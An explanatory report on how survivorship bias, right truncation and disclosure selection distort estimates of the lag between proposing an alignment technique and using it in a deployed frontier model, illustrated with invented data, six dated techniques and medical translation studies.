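# Survivorship and selection bias in estimates of how long alignment techniques take to be adopted

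## What an adoption lag measures and why a sample of successes distorts it

An adoption lag is the time from an alignment technique's first public proposal to its first use in a deployed frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Alignment is the work of getting such systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests, including those of their developers, rather than unintended and undesirable goals. This wording follows *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The lag matters because a technique protects very few people while it exists only in a paper.

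Averaging the time from first proposal to adoption over techniques that companies are known to use gives a biased estimate of the lag, and adding more such techniques does not remove the bias. The sample has survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only the cases that succeeded, so it cannot show how often proposals are never adopted. It also tends to miss slow adoptions that are still under way, which makes adoption look faster than it is.

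### What counts as a technique, a proposal and a deployment

An alignment technique is a method specific enough that a second team could apply it to another model. The best-known examples change how a company trains a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human comparison with an AI's judgments, based on a written list of principles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same sort of comparisons as RLHF, but without a separate model that scores answers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) names these three training methods in its template for reporting alignment claims.

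The same paper argues that training a model with one of these methods is not, on its own, evidence of how the model behaves in deployment. An adoption date therefore shows that a company used a technique, but not whether it worked. There is some evidence that safety work in general has helped. *Positive Alignment* (2026) credits it with models that follow instructions more reliably and respect the limits that developers and users set.

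An adoption lag is measured from the first public proposal, meaning a paper, preprint or post that describes the technique well enough for others to try it. It excludes the research time before publication, which matters to anyone planning a project. If a deadline is two years away and a team needs nine months to get from idea to paper, only fifteen months remain for adoption, so the probability of adoption within two years overstates the team's chances of meeting the deadline. If a company invents a method, ships it and publishes afterwards, the measured lag is negative.

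California law provides a usable definition of deployment, the other end of the lag. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The leading models of 2022 and 2023 fell below that threshold, so a study of past adoptions has to judge "frontier" by the standards of each date.

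This meaning of deployment excludes internal use, although a company may apply a technique to an unreleased model months before any customer uses it. Pistillo and colleagues describe the agents that companies run internally as the real frontier of AI capabilities. Someone who worries mainly about what AI agents do inside companies would want a lag that ends at first internal use, but that is much harder to observe. Outsiders can check a release date, which is a good reason to end the lag there.

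### Setting the lag against a date

People want to know the adoption lag mostly so that they can compare it with a deadline. One such deadline is what Pistillo and colleagues call the completion of "handoff", when AI agents do all of a company's AI research and development, including decisions about safety and release, with no human in the loop. Their November 2026 report says frontier companies expect to reach this point between 2027 and 2028, which leaves little more than two years at most. If techniques typically take five years to go from proposal to product, a new one will arrive too late to help, but it might arrive in time if they take one year.

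Marius Hobbhahn writes in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) that, with only two or three years until AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company, it is reasonable to plan on improved versions of present tools and no major scientific breakthrough in alignment. Similarly, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that strategies that take a long time to pay off are most valuable if the deadline is distant.

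In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that research can be worth starting even if it is too slow to be adopted in time. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could be handed to AIs that can do research, once they exist, and would give them a direction that people had chosen. If he is right, a long lag is still a reason not to expect a technique to be adopted by the ordinary route before the deadline, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the research deserves funding.

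### Duration and probability

The question "How long does adoption take?" can mean how long it took for the techniques that companies adopted, or how likely a company is to adopt a new proposal within t years. A planner with a deadline needs that probability, but a list of successes gives only durations.

Three quantities connect the two questions. Let π be the eventual adoption share, the fraction of candidates that companies will ever adopt, where the candidates are all the proposed techniques that could have been adopted. Let G(t) be the fraction of those eventual adoptions that happen within t years of proposal. Let F(t) be the probability that a new proposal finds its way into a deployed frontier model within t years. For that to happen the technique has to belong to the share that companies ever adopt, and its lag has to be t or less, so the two fractions multiply:

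F(t) = π · G(t)

As t grows, G(t) climbs to 1, while F(t) climbs only as far as π and stays there.

The formula comes from medical statistics, where some patients never have the relapse being studied. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it as F(t) = p · F₀(t), where 1 − p is the cured share. (They use G for something else, the distribution of the times at which observation of a patient stops.) *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (2025) uses π as this report does, for the probability that a subject will eventually have the event. The "cured" alignment techniques are the ones that no company ever uses, so the term doesn't imply a good outcome as it does in a cancer trial.

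If π is below 1, some proposals are never adopted, so new proposals have no finite average lag. Any "average adoption lag" is therefore an average over only the proposals that were adopted.

### Three filters between the proposals and the published sample

A technique appears in a published list of adoptions only if a company adopts it, the adoption happens before data collection ends, and someone discloses it. The first condition excludes techniques that are never adopted, and with them all information about π. The second excludes adoptions that are still to come, which are disproportionately the slow ones. The third excludes techniques that companies use but nobody has disclosed.

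This last kind of error is called disclosure selection, and its direction is hard to guess. The published lags will be too short if companies publicise the methods they adopted quickly and never mention the older ones, and too long if companies hide their newest methods from competitors and talk freely about established ones.

Drug safety data have the same structure. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* deals with databases that include a patient only if the drug causes a reaction, the reaction occurs by the day of the analysis, and somebody reports it. The study aims to estimate the time to onset among patients who will eventually have the reaction, which corresponds to G. Estimating the share of all treated patients who will have it, which corresponds to π, is a separate problem.

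### An invented data set

This example uses invented numbers and is simpler than any real history. At the start of each of eight years, researchers propose 20 alignment techniques. Companies adopt 5 of each 20 after exactly one year, adopt another 5 after exactly five years, and never adopt the other 10. The data end at the close of year eight and include adoptions on the last day. For now, companies disclose everything, so the disclosure filter has no effect.

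The twenty techniques proposed each year form a cohort, a group followed forward from the time of proposal. Follow-up time, the time between proposal and the closing day, falls from eight years for the first cohort to one year for the eighth.

| Invented data: year of proposal | Follow-up time | Proposed | Adopted after 1 year | Adopted after 5 years | Adoption still to come at the close | Never adopted |
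|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–4 | 8 to 5 years | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Years 5–8 | 4 to 1 years | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| All | | 160 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

By the closing day, companies have adopted 60 of the 160 techniques, 40 quickly and 20 slowly. Another 20 slow adoptions will happen after that day.

Researchers propose one of those 20 techniques at the start of year six, and a company adopts it five years later, at the end of year ten. What an analyst knows about the technique at the end of year eight depends on how she collected her data. If she recorded every proposal as it appeared, her file has a row for the technique with its proposal date, three years of follow-up and no adoption. She knows only that its lag exceeds three years, which is called right censoring. If she instead started from the released models and worked back to the techniques used in them, the technique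 has no row, and she can't tell from her file that it exists. This is right truncation, in which a technique enters the data only once a company has adopted it, so unfinished lags are missing altogether.

Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, make the same distinction for delays such as the one between infection and symptoms. They also warn that excluding right-censored cases is equivalent to truncating the data and makes the delay look too short. An analyst who starts with all 160 invented techniques but deletes the 100 that lack an adoption date is left with the same biased sample as one who listed only the 60 adopted techniques.

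Even if she keeps those 100 rows, she cannot tell which techniques will succeed later. Suppose two techniques date from year six, and one will succeed in year ten while the other never will. Their rows are identical on the closing day. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe the same difficulty with patients when follow-up is too short, because a patient who has not relapsed may be cured or may relapse later.

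The 60 successes have an average lag of (40 × 1 + 20 × 5) / 60, or 2.33 years. The true mean is 3 years over all 80 techniques that companies will eventually adopt, 40 fast and 40 slow. The average for the successes is lower only because it leaves out the 20 slow adoptions that happen after the closing date.

Truncation can also create a false trend. In the invented data, the successes from years one to four have an average lag of 3 years, and those from years five to eight an average of 1 year. In a plot by year of proposal, adoption would seem to have become three times as fast, although companies behaved identically throughout. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give a real example, a sample of people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the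 sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in less than 5. The later group will show a shorter average time to death even if the disease takes the same course in both.

A short observation period makes the distortion worse. If the invented data had ended at the close of year four, the successes would have been 20 techniques with a lag of one year each, with no sign of the slower half of all adoptions. Seaman and colleagues make the general point that truncated data cannot show what share of delays is longer than the longest delay the sample could have contained. Alignment research on large models is a young field, so this problem applies to any real list of adopted techniques.

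Using the average as a forecast causes a much larger error than the difference between 2.33 and 3 years. Suppose a planner in the invented world has a deadline 2.33 years away. A new proposal has a 25% chance of being adopted by then. Companies eventually adopt only half of all proposals, so π is 0.5, and only half of the techniques they adopt have a lag that short, so G(2.33) is also 0.5. Multiplying the two gives F(2.33) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The planner could overestimate this chance if she looked only at the sample of successes, where the average lag is exactly 2.33 years and 40 of the 60 techniques, or 67%, took less.

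Correcting the mean would not fix her forecast. Statistical methods can sometimes account for the missing slow adoptions, but if she replaced 2.33 years with the true mean of 3 and moved her deadline to match, the chance of adoption by then would still be 25%, because no technique in the invented data is adopted between the first year and the fifth. The chance rises to 50% at five years and stays there.

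## What a list of publicly known adoptions contains

To estimate adoption lags for real techniques, most people would read what AI companies publish about their models, note which alignment techniques come up, and look up when each was first proposed. Existing collections help with the first two steps. Agafonoff's *LLM Safety Mechanisms Explorer* matches companies' documents against a catalogue of safety techniques to show which company reports using what. The project's description doesn't mention proposal dates, so anyone computing lags has to find those separately. Every match also starts from a company's document, so the collection is right-truncated, meaning it leaves out techniques that nobody has adopted yet.

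A company's mention of a technique is not enough to date its adoption. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, used deliberate attacks on a model to produce training data, but *Current AI safety techniques?*, an online post collecting what OpenAI and Anthropic say they do, notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic uses this in practice. A careful list therefore leaves the technique out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes many safeguards that its members have "employed or researched", including classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, and probes, which look for warning signs in its internal activity. That wording doesn't distinguish use from study, and the Forum gives no first-use dates, so a list-maker would need the relevant company's release documents to add a row for either one.

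### Six techniques and their dates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the oldest technique on the list. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips, fitted a model to predict which clip people would prefer, and trained an agent to score well on that prediction. Their agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots.

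On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default language models on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credits human feedback for the improvement and describes the release as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. The lag was therefore 55 months.

The same announcement could also give an adoption date of January 2021, when OpenAI began offering InstructGPT models in beta, which would make the lag 43 months. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that the early versions were trained only on demonstrations, which are answers people wrote for the model to imitate, and not on people's preferences between answers.

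January 2022 may be too early. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method from the one it was describing. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes davinci-003 as a true RLHF model and its predecessor, davinci-002, as a product of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated samples. (Scale AI was one of the firms that supplied OpenAI's labellers.) OpenAI introduced davinci-003 in 2022, so counting only true RLHF models could add up to 11 months to the lag.

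Constitutional AI has a much shorter history. Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022) in December 2022 and released its chatbot Claude on 14 March 2023. The lag is 3 months if the first Claude used the method. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) credits the company's research into "helpful, honest, and harmless" systems without naming Constitutional AI. *Current AI safety techniques?* does say that Anthropic uses the method, so the adoption is well enough documented, but the March 2023 adoption date is inferred.

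It is also unclear when Claude's deployment began. Companies such as Notion and Quora had worked with Claude for some months in a closed alpha, possibly since before the paper came out. California's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation, which may or may not cover the alpha. Anthropic describes the alpha as a way to test its systems, but Quora was also offering Claude to its own users.

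OpenAI used rule-based rewards in a product before it published the method. During reinforcement learning, a language model checks an answer against written rules, such as whether a refusal contains a brief apology, and the result counts towards the reward. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents this as a new method but also states that the company had used it since the launch of GPT-4, which was in March 2023. Louisy (2024), in *OpenAI to implement new AI models to rank its own safety*, dates the announcement to 24 July 2024. The lag from announcement to adoption is therefore −16 months, or −20 if measured from the November preprint by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*.

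The adoption time could also be put at zero. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already describes "rule-based reward models", in which a GPT-4 classifier sorts answers according to a rubric and rewards the model for refusing harmful requests or for not refusing safe ones. If that description was detailed enough for another team to try the method, OpenAI proposed and deployed it in the same month. The more elaborate 2024 version breaks the rules into simple true-or-false statements and learns from a small data set how much weight to give each. Someone who considers this a separate technique can't count GPT-4 as its first deployment, even though OpenAI's announcement implies that it was.

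The instruction hierarchy deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024) compares existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes training them to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the 2024 work the first training-based response to the problem, which supports dating the proposal to April 2024.

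OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) calls it the first model to apply the method. This gives a lag of 3 months, and hardly any other adoption comes with such an explicit statement. But GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, less capable than OpenAI's existing GPT-4o. A list-maker who counts only frontier models would have to use o1 instead. In o1's system card, a safety report that companies publish alongside a release, OpenAI (2024) says it trained o1 on examples of conflicting messages to teach it to prioritize system messages over developers' messages, and developers' messages over users'. The card is dated 5 December 2024, which makes the lag 8 months.

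OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment when it published the method on 20 December 2024. Models trained this way learn the text of the company's safety policies and reason about it before answering. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company first generates answers with the relevant policy in the prompt. It then trains the model on the prompts and answers with the policy removed, so that the model has to recall the rules itself. The company then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policies.

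OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first model in the series, to ChatGPT users on 12 September (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). In a system card of the same date, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its models could reason about safety policies in context, but did not name the method. The same passage in the December card includes the words "through deliberative alignment". The adoption lag is therefore −3 months.

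Filtering of training data is the hardest of the six to put a date on. Ouyang and colleagues cite an August 2021 paper by Helen Ngo and colleagues, who wrote a set of trigger phrases and removed documents if a language model gave those phrases a high probability of following them. Models trained on the remaining text produced less harmful output but were slightly worse at modelling language. By July 2024, OpenAI was filtering hate speech, adult content and spam, among other things, out of its pre-training data, and it listed the same safety measures for GPT-4o mini as for GPT-4o. It did not claim that these were the first models to benefit, so the 35 months between the two dates are an upper limit on the lag. The match between the paper and OpenAI's practice is also loose, because OpenAI does not say that it uses Ngo's method.

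The table gives each lag as the difference between two calendar months.

| Technique | First public proposal | First reported use | Lag in months | Proposer | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022, InstructGPT | 55 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Christiano and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Filtering of training data | August 2021 | By July 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 35 at most | Ngo and colleagues (Cohere) | Ouyang and colleagues; OpenAI |
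| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, Claude (inferred) | 3 | Anthropic | *Constitutional AI*; Anthropic |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024, GPT-4o mini | 3 | OpenAI | *The Instruction Hierarchy*; OpenAI |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | September 2024, o1-preview | −3 | OpenAI | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Rule-based rewards | July 2024 | March 2023, GPT-4 | −16 | OpenAI | Louisy; OpenAI |

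### The uncorrected figure

The median lag in this sample is 3 months, the mean is 12.8 months, and the lags range from −16 to 55 months. These figures are uncorrected, so they describe only adoptions that companies have already made and disclosed.

The mean depends heavily on one case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without it, the mean falls from 12.8 months to 4.4, and removing filtering as well lowers it to about −3. So someone who thinks of RLHF as the typical alignment success will expect a wait of years, while someone who began following the field in 2022 might conclude that there is no wait.

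The median stays at 3 months when the longest case is removed. But with six techniques, it is the average of the two middle values, which belong to Constitutional AI and the instruction hierarchy, and both are open to reasonable dispute. If GPT-4o mini doesn't count as a frontier model, the instruction hierarchy's lag becomes 8 months and the median 5.5. If instead Claude's closed alpha counts as deployment and began in the month of the Constitutional AI paper, the median is 1.5.

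The table also appears to show that adoption has become much faster. The two long lags belong to techniques from 2017 and 2021, and no technique proposed since then has a lag above 3 months. Some of this speedup may be real, because companies now have products and training pipelines that can take in a new method, which they lacked in 2017. But truncation would produce the same pattern, as it did in the invented data. As of December 2026, a technique proposed in April 2024 can have a lag of at most 32 months. Any 2024 technique that will take as long as RLHF did is still missing from the list.

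### Company techniques and outside techniques

In five of the six cases, the company that adopted the technique had also proposed it, alone or with others. These five have a median lag of 3 months and a mean of 8.4 months. Researchers at Cohere, another AI developer, proposed the sixth technique, filtering. The sample contains no technique from a university or an independent researcher. OpenAI accounts for every adoption except Claude's, so the sample largely reflects one company's habits.

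When a company adopts its own method, it controls both the publication date and the adoption date. Its researchers can spend a year developing a technique and testing it on the company's own models, then publish once they know it works. By then, the company has completed most of the steps that make adoption slow: noticing the idea, reproducing it at scale, checking that it doesn't damage the model and persuading the product team. Because the lag is measured from publication, it is close to zero however long these steps took.

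When a company publishes after the release, the size of the negative lag depends only on when the company wrote the paper. If OpenAI had published deliberative alignment in June 2024 instead of December, the lag would be 3 months instead of −3, even though the research and the release would be the same. For rule-based rewards, the 16 months between GPT-4 and the announcement are a delay in disclosure, but they lower an average that is supposed to describe adoption.

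With an outside researcher's method, everything a company would do before publishing a method of its own has to happen after the paper appears. Someone at the company must first come across the idea and decide it is worth the computing time. Short or negative lags for company methods don't measure how long that takes. The only row close to the outsider's situation is filtering, with a lag of up to 35 months, and one loosely matched case is not enough to support an estimate.

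Learning from human feedback had strong support inside OpenAI, so it isn't a second case, even though half of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind. OpenAI co-proposed the technique, and the paper's first two authors, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Adoption still took four and a half years, and for much of that time the technique wasn't ready for a language product. Ouyang and colleagues recount how researchers moved it from robots and games to summarising text in 2019 and 2020, before anyone applied it to a broad range of instructions. An outside idea at a similarly early stage would need the same development, but without its inventors on the staff.

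### Tracing a technique to an older ancestor

Every lag in the table depends on when we decide the technique began, and the papers often cite earlier work that could count as the start. For filtering, Ouyang and colleagues also cite Jing Xu and colleagues, who in October 2020 included data filtering among several ways to make chatbots safer. Counting from that date lengthens the filtering lag from 35 months to 45 and raises the sample mean from 12.8 months to 14.5, but doesn't change the median.

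Learning from human feedback has a longer history. Christiano and colleagues write that their 2017 algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The earlier researchers had tried it on small problems, where they could assume that the reward was a simple weighted sum of hand-chosen features, and the 2017 paper made it work with deep learning. Counting from 2012 gives a lag of nine to ten years and a sample mean of 22 to 24 months. A later start is equally defensible, because the technique OpenAI deployed worked on language, and the first language applications that Ouyang and colleagues cite date from 2019. Counting from 2019 gives a lag of two to three years and a mean of 8 to 10 months.

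People disagree about whether deliberative alignment derives from Constitutional AI. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reports in its explainer *Deliberative alignment* that some people find the two quite similar, since both train a model on a fixed set of principles and use AI to judge the results. Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, likewise tells readers to note the similarities as well as the differences. OpenAI stresses that Constitutional AI uses the principles only to produce training labels, so the model never learns their text, whereas deliberative alignment teaches the model the text and has it reason about that text when it answers.

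OpenAI's distinction seems substantial enough for a separate row. But if a list-maker measures the lag from the Constitutional AI paper, it is 21 months instead of −3, and the sample median rises from 3 months to 12. If she counts the two as one technique, the row disappears, because Claude had already used it.

Choosing the older ancestor in all three cases gives a median of 12 months and a mean of 27 to 29 months. This choice can more than double the uncorrected figure without any new information about what companies did.

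There has to be some limit on how far back a list-maker traces a method. *The Instruction Hierarchy* cites 1965 work on operating system privileges, but nobody would say that OpenAI took 59 years to adopt the idea. A workable rule is to count from the first publication from which another team could have applied the method to a language model. For learning from human feedback, this rule replaces 2017, the best-known date on the list, with 2019. The rule doesn't settle how to count later versions of a method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* extends the hierarchy to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is. If a company used that version, a list-maker would have to decide whether it was a new adoption or an upgrade.

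### What such a list can prove

A list of successes is good evidence that fast adoption is possible. By the company's own account, the instruction hierarchy went from a public paper to paying customers in three months, and it reached a frontier model within eight months. One well-documented case like this refutes the claim that new alignment methods always take years to reach a product. Survivorship bias doesn't weaken that refutation, because slower cases missing from the list wouldn't make the claim true. If a plan assumes only that a company could put a newly published technique into a model within a year, the list supports that assumption, at least for techniques the company developed itself.

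The list also suggests what makes a technique easy to adopt. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that methods which make models worse at tasks people care about are less likely to be used in practice, and described a change to its training that kept this loss in performance small. Several of the later techniques save money or time. With constitutional AI, a company doesn't have to collect new human labels whenever its objectives change. Rule-based rewards fit into the usual RLHF process and need little human data, and deliberative alignment generates its training examples automatically.

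The list can't show how much low cost and a good fit with existing training speed up adoption, because many techniques that no company ever used may have been just as cheap and easy to fit in. Finding out would require a list that includes those techniques. Both features plausibly help, though, and a researcher who wants companies to use her work would do well to aim for them.

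## What medicine learned by following failures as well as successes

Alignment research on large models is too young for anyone to have followed its unused techniques for decades, but such long follow-up is possible in medicine. In a 2003 study of adoption lags, a group of medical researchers followed promising laboratory findings forward. In a second study five years later, an overlapping team traced famous treatments back to their origins.

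### The same question from opposite ends

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed forward 101 articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six prominent journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, whose authors clearly stated that their work promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, some 19 to 24 years after publication, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomized trial, and 19 had led to one with favourable results. Five had reached licensed clinical use, and doctors used only one of those extensively. Greek and Greek (2010), in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, cite a commentary that identifies it as the ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure.

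This study counts the 96 findings that did not lead to a licence as well as the five that did, so we can use it to estimate F(t), the probability that a finding leads to a licence within time t. For t of around 20 years, F(t) is about 5%.

The backward study, which Science-Based Medicine quotes at length, is *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008). It started with 32 treatments, each backed by at least one article from 1990 to 2004 that claimed the treatment worked and was cited at least 1,000 times. It then traced each treatment back to the earliest article on making or isolating it, or to the earliest patent. The median time from that first description to the highly cited article was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ranged from 14 to 44 years.

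Subtracting the 2003 study's follow-up of about 20 years from the 24 years that discoveries take does not show that many of the 101 findings were close to medical use, because the two studies measure different intervals. The 2003 study counts from when scientists promise a medical use to, at the latest, a licence and wide use. The 24-year figure counts from when someone first describes a substance, perhaps with no medical use in mind, to a famous paper, which may appear years after doctors start prescribing the drug.

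The comparison does show that the backward study cannot measure how many findings failed. The 32 treatments might be the survivors of 100 candidates or of 10,000, and the median would be 24 years either way. The 2008 team knew about this gap, since their paper opens with the result for the 101 findings.

The citation rule also leaves out many successes. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, argues that the rule favours treatments for common or high-profile diseases and misses both bone marrow transplants and the antibodies used against cancer. A list of alignment techniques built from the best-known papers will have the same problem.

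*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) covered 367 therapies from 122 reviews of animal research, including those that had not reached human studies. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had entered a human study, 40% had entered a randomized trial and 5% had regulatory approval. The researchers could not estimate an overall median lag because fewer than half of the 367 had entered human studies. The medians they report are 5 years to a human study, 7 to a randomized trial and 10 to approval, and each covers only the therapies that reached that stage.

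The paper's abstract gives those three medians without stating the condition. Someone who reads only the abstract could conclude that a new therapy normally takes ten years to be approved, when most are never approved. Even the 5% may be too high, since Ineichen and colleagues suspect that researchers write such reviews more often in fields where some therapy has already succeeded. The data also include 49 therapies whose first recorded animal experiment came after the first clinical trial, so negative lags are not unique to AI companies.

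### What the failures made visible

Because the 2003 team kept the unsuccessful findings, they could see that findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. If alignment techniques have a similar cut-off, an analyst could assume that techniques still unadopted by then will probably never be adopted, and could estimate the eventual adoption share π without waiting indefinitely.

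Nobody knows where that cut-off would be for alignment. Ten years doesn't work as a default, because as of December 2026 even the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback has been public for less than that. AI companies replace their models so often that a technique could become obsolete much sooner. But adoption can also be delayed until the technology a technique needs is available, as happened with learning from human feedback while researchers moved it from games to language.

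The 2008 study includes several treatments that were revived after a very long time. Vitamin E and oestrogens had been available for many decades before researchers claimed in the 1990s that they greatly improved survival. Such cases are compatible with the cut-off of 10 to 12 years, because there are so many old substances that a few revivals will turn up in a sample of famous treatments even if hardly any old substances ever find a new use. Only the forward study can show how rare these revivals are, and only for its first two decades.

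The 2003 study also found that findings moved to human testing about eight times as fast when at least one author worked in industry, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 19. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), takes this to mean that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the beginning and seldom pick up work others have done independently. Alternatively, companies may join projects that already look closest to a product and would have moved quickly anyway.

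Both explanations suggest that alignment techniques from outside the AI companies will be slower to reach a product, or less likely to. This matters because companies helped propose five of the six techniques on the list of known adoptions. For an outside researcher, recruiting a co-author at an AI company will speed up adoption if Ioannidis is right, but may do very little if companies are only picking techniques that were already likely to succeed. The eightfold figure should not be applied to AI, because its interval is wide and it describes the move to human testing, which has no close equivalent there.

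Keeping records of failures also lets researchers check whether the best candidates advance. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 agents tested in animals as stroke treatments. The agents that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that did not. Data on only the agents that advanced would not have shown this. Without results for the alignment techniques that companies passed over, it would be unwise to assume that the ones they use performed best in research.

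### Where the figure of 17 years comes from

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that estimated this lag and found that few were comparable. Several had reached 17 years by measuring different things.

| Estimate | Start | End | What the 17 years is |
|---|---|---|---|
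| Balas and Boren, 2000 | Original research | Use in practice | A sum of phases from separate studies |
| Grant and colleagues, 2003 | Oldest of four generations of papers on newborn care | Most recent generation | The value for three of five advances; the others took 13 and 21 years |
| Wratschko, 2009 | Discovery of a drug | Sale | The top of a range that starts at 10 years |

The sum in the first row includes a figure from a study that reported a range of 6 to 13 years. According to Morris and colleagues, allowing for that range puts the total anywhere from 17 to 23 years. They also suggest that different studies might converge on one number because citation indexes, other records and people's memories reach back only so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure.

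Balas and Boren also did their own analysis, which people seldom quote. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, explain that it covered nine areas of medicine, where use of a new practice grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, half of the patients who could benefit get the practice 15.6 years after a landmark study. Reaching half of patients is different from first use, and in AI it would correspond roughly to half of all frontier models using a technique. Thomson and colleagues found that 77 of 135 recent articles citing Balas and Boren cite it for the 17 years.

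Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, note that some of the 17-year estimates average over all the studies that clinical guidelines cite, including quite late ones. They tried instead to measure whole histories, from when someone defined a treatment and chose it for testing to its national introduction in the UK. Six of their seven cases took between 18 and 49 years. For the seventh, smoking reduction, the lag depends on which evidence and which policy one counts. The first evidence that smoking causes illness came 26 years before a ban on television advertising and 54 years before a wider advertising ban. Widespread smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking.

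Anyone who reports an adoption lag for an alignment technique should say which events start and end it. Readers can learn little from "three months" unless they know it runs from a paper's publication to a small model's release.

### How a sample of successes can make adoption look slow

In the invented data set, looking only at successes made adoption seem too fast, because the slow adoptions had not yet happened when data collection ended. But the medical studies that work backwards tend to report very long lags. A sample of successes can give a lag that is too short or too long, depending on the period the analyst draws it from.

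Suppose an analyst of the invented data counts only adoptions from the end of year five to the end of year eight. She gets 20 fast ones and 20 slow ones, with an average lag of 3 years, which happens to be the true mean. Now change the invented history so that researchers propose nothing after year four. The same four closing years contain 20 adoptions, all of them slow, and the average is 5 years. The true mean is still 3, and companies behave identically in both versions. The fast adoptions all happened before she started counting. (If the number of proposals grows instead, the error tends to go the other way, because recent techniques dominate the sample and only the quick ones have had time to arrive.)

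Studies that sample adoptions from a late period and set no limit on how old an idea can be will include some very old ideas. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) traced the research on the biological targets of drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014. For the 102 products whose research history followed a recognisable growth curve, the median lag from the start of that research to approval was 36 years. Morris and colleagues' table includes a 1976 study that traces the electrocardiogram back 306 years.

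The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a success. For some of the 32 treatments in the 2008 study, later research contradicted the claims in famous papers or found smaller benefits. These treatments had a median lag of 44 years, compared with about 17 for the others. Old substances with exaggerated new claims had raised the overall median to 24 years.

The list of known alignment adoptions probably understates the lags of recent techniques and overstates those of the oldest ones, and both errors make adoption seem to have sped up. Truncation leaves out recent techniques that will take longer to be adopted, while the oldest techniques could only have long lags. OpenAI first applied its alignment research to its product in January 2022, so any technique from 2017 on a list of its adoptions must have a lag of at least four years, even if the company would have used it sooner with a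 suitable product.

### Trials, licences and software

A sceptic could reply that medicine is slow because of regulation. Drug companies have to test a product on people in several phases and then win approval, which takes 7.5 or 8.2 years in the United States, according to the estimates that Morris and colleagues list. An AI company doesn't need approval to change its training method, and OpenAI shipped a model with the instruction hierarchy three months after publishing the technique.

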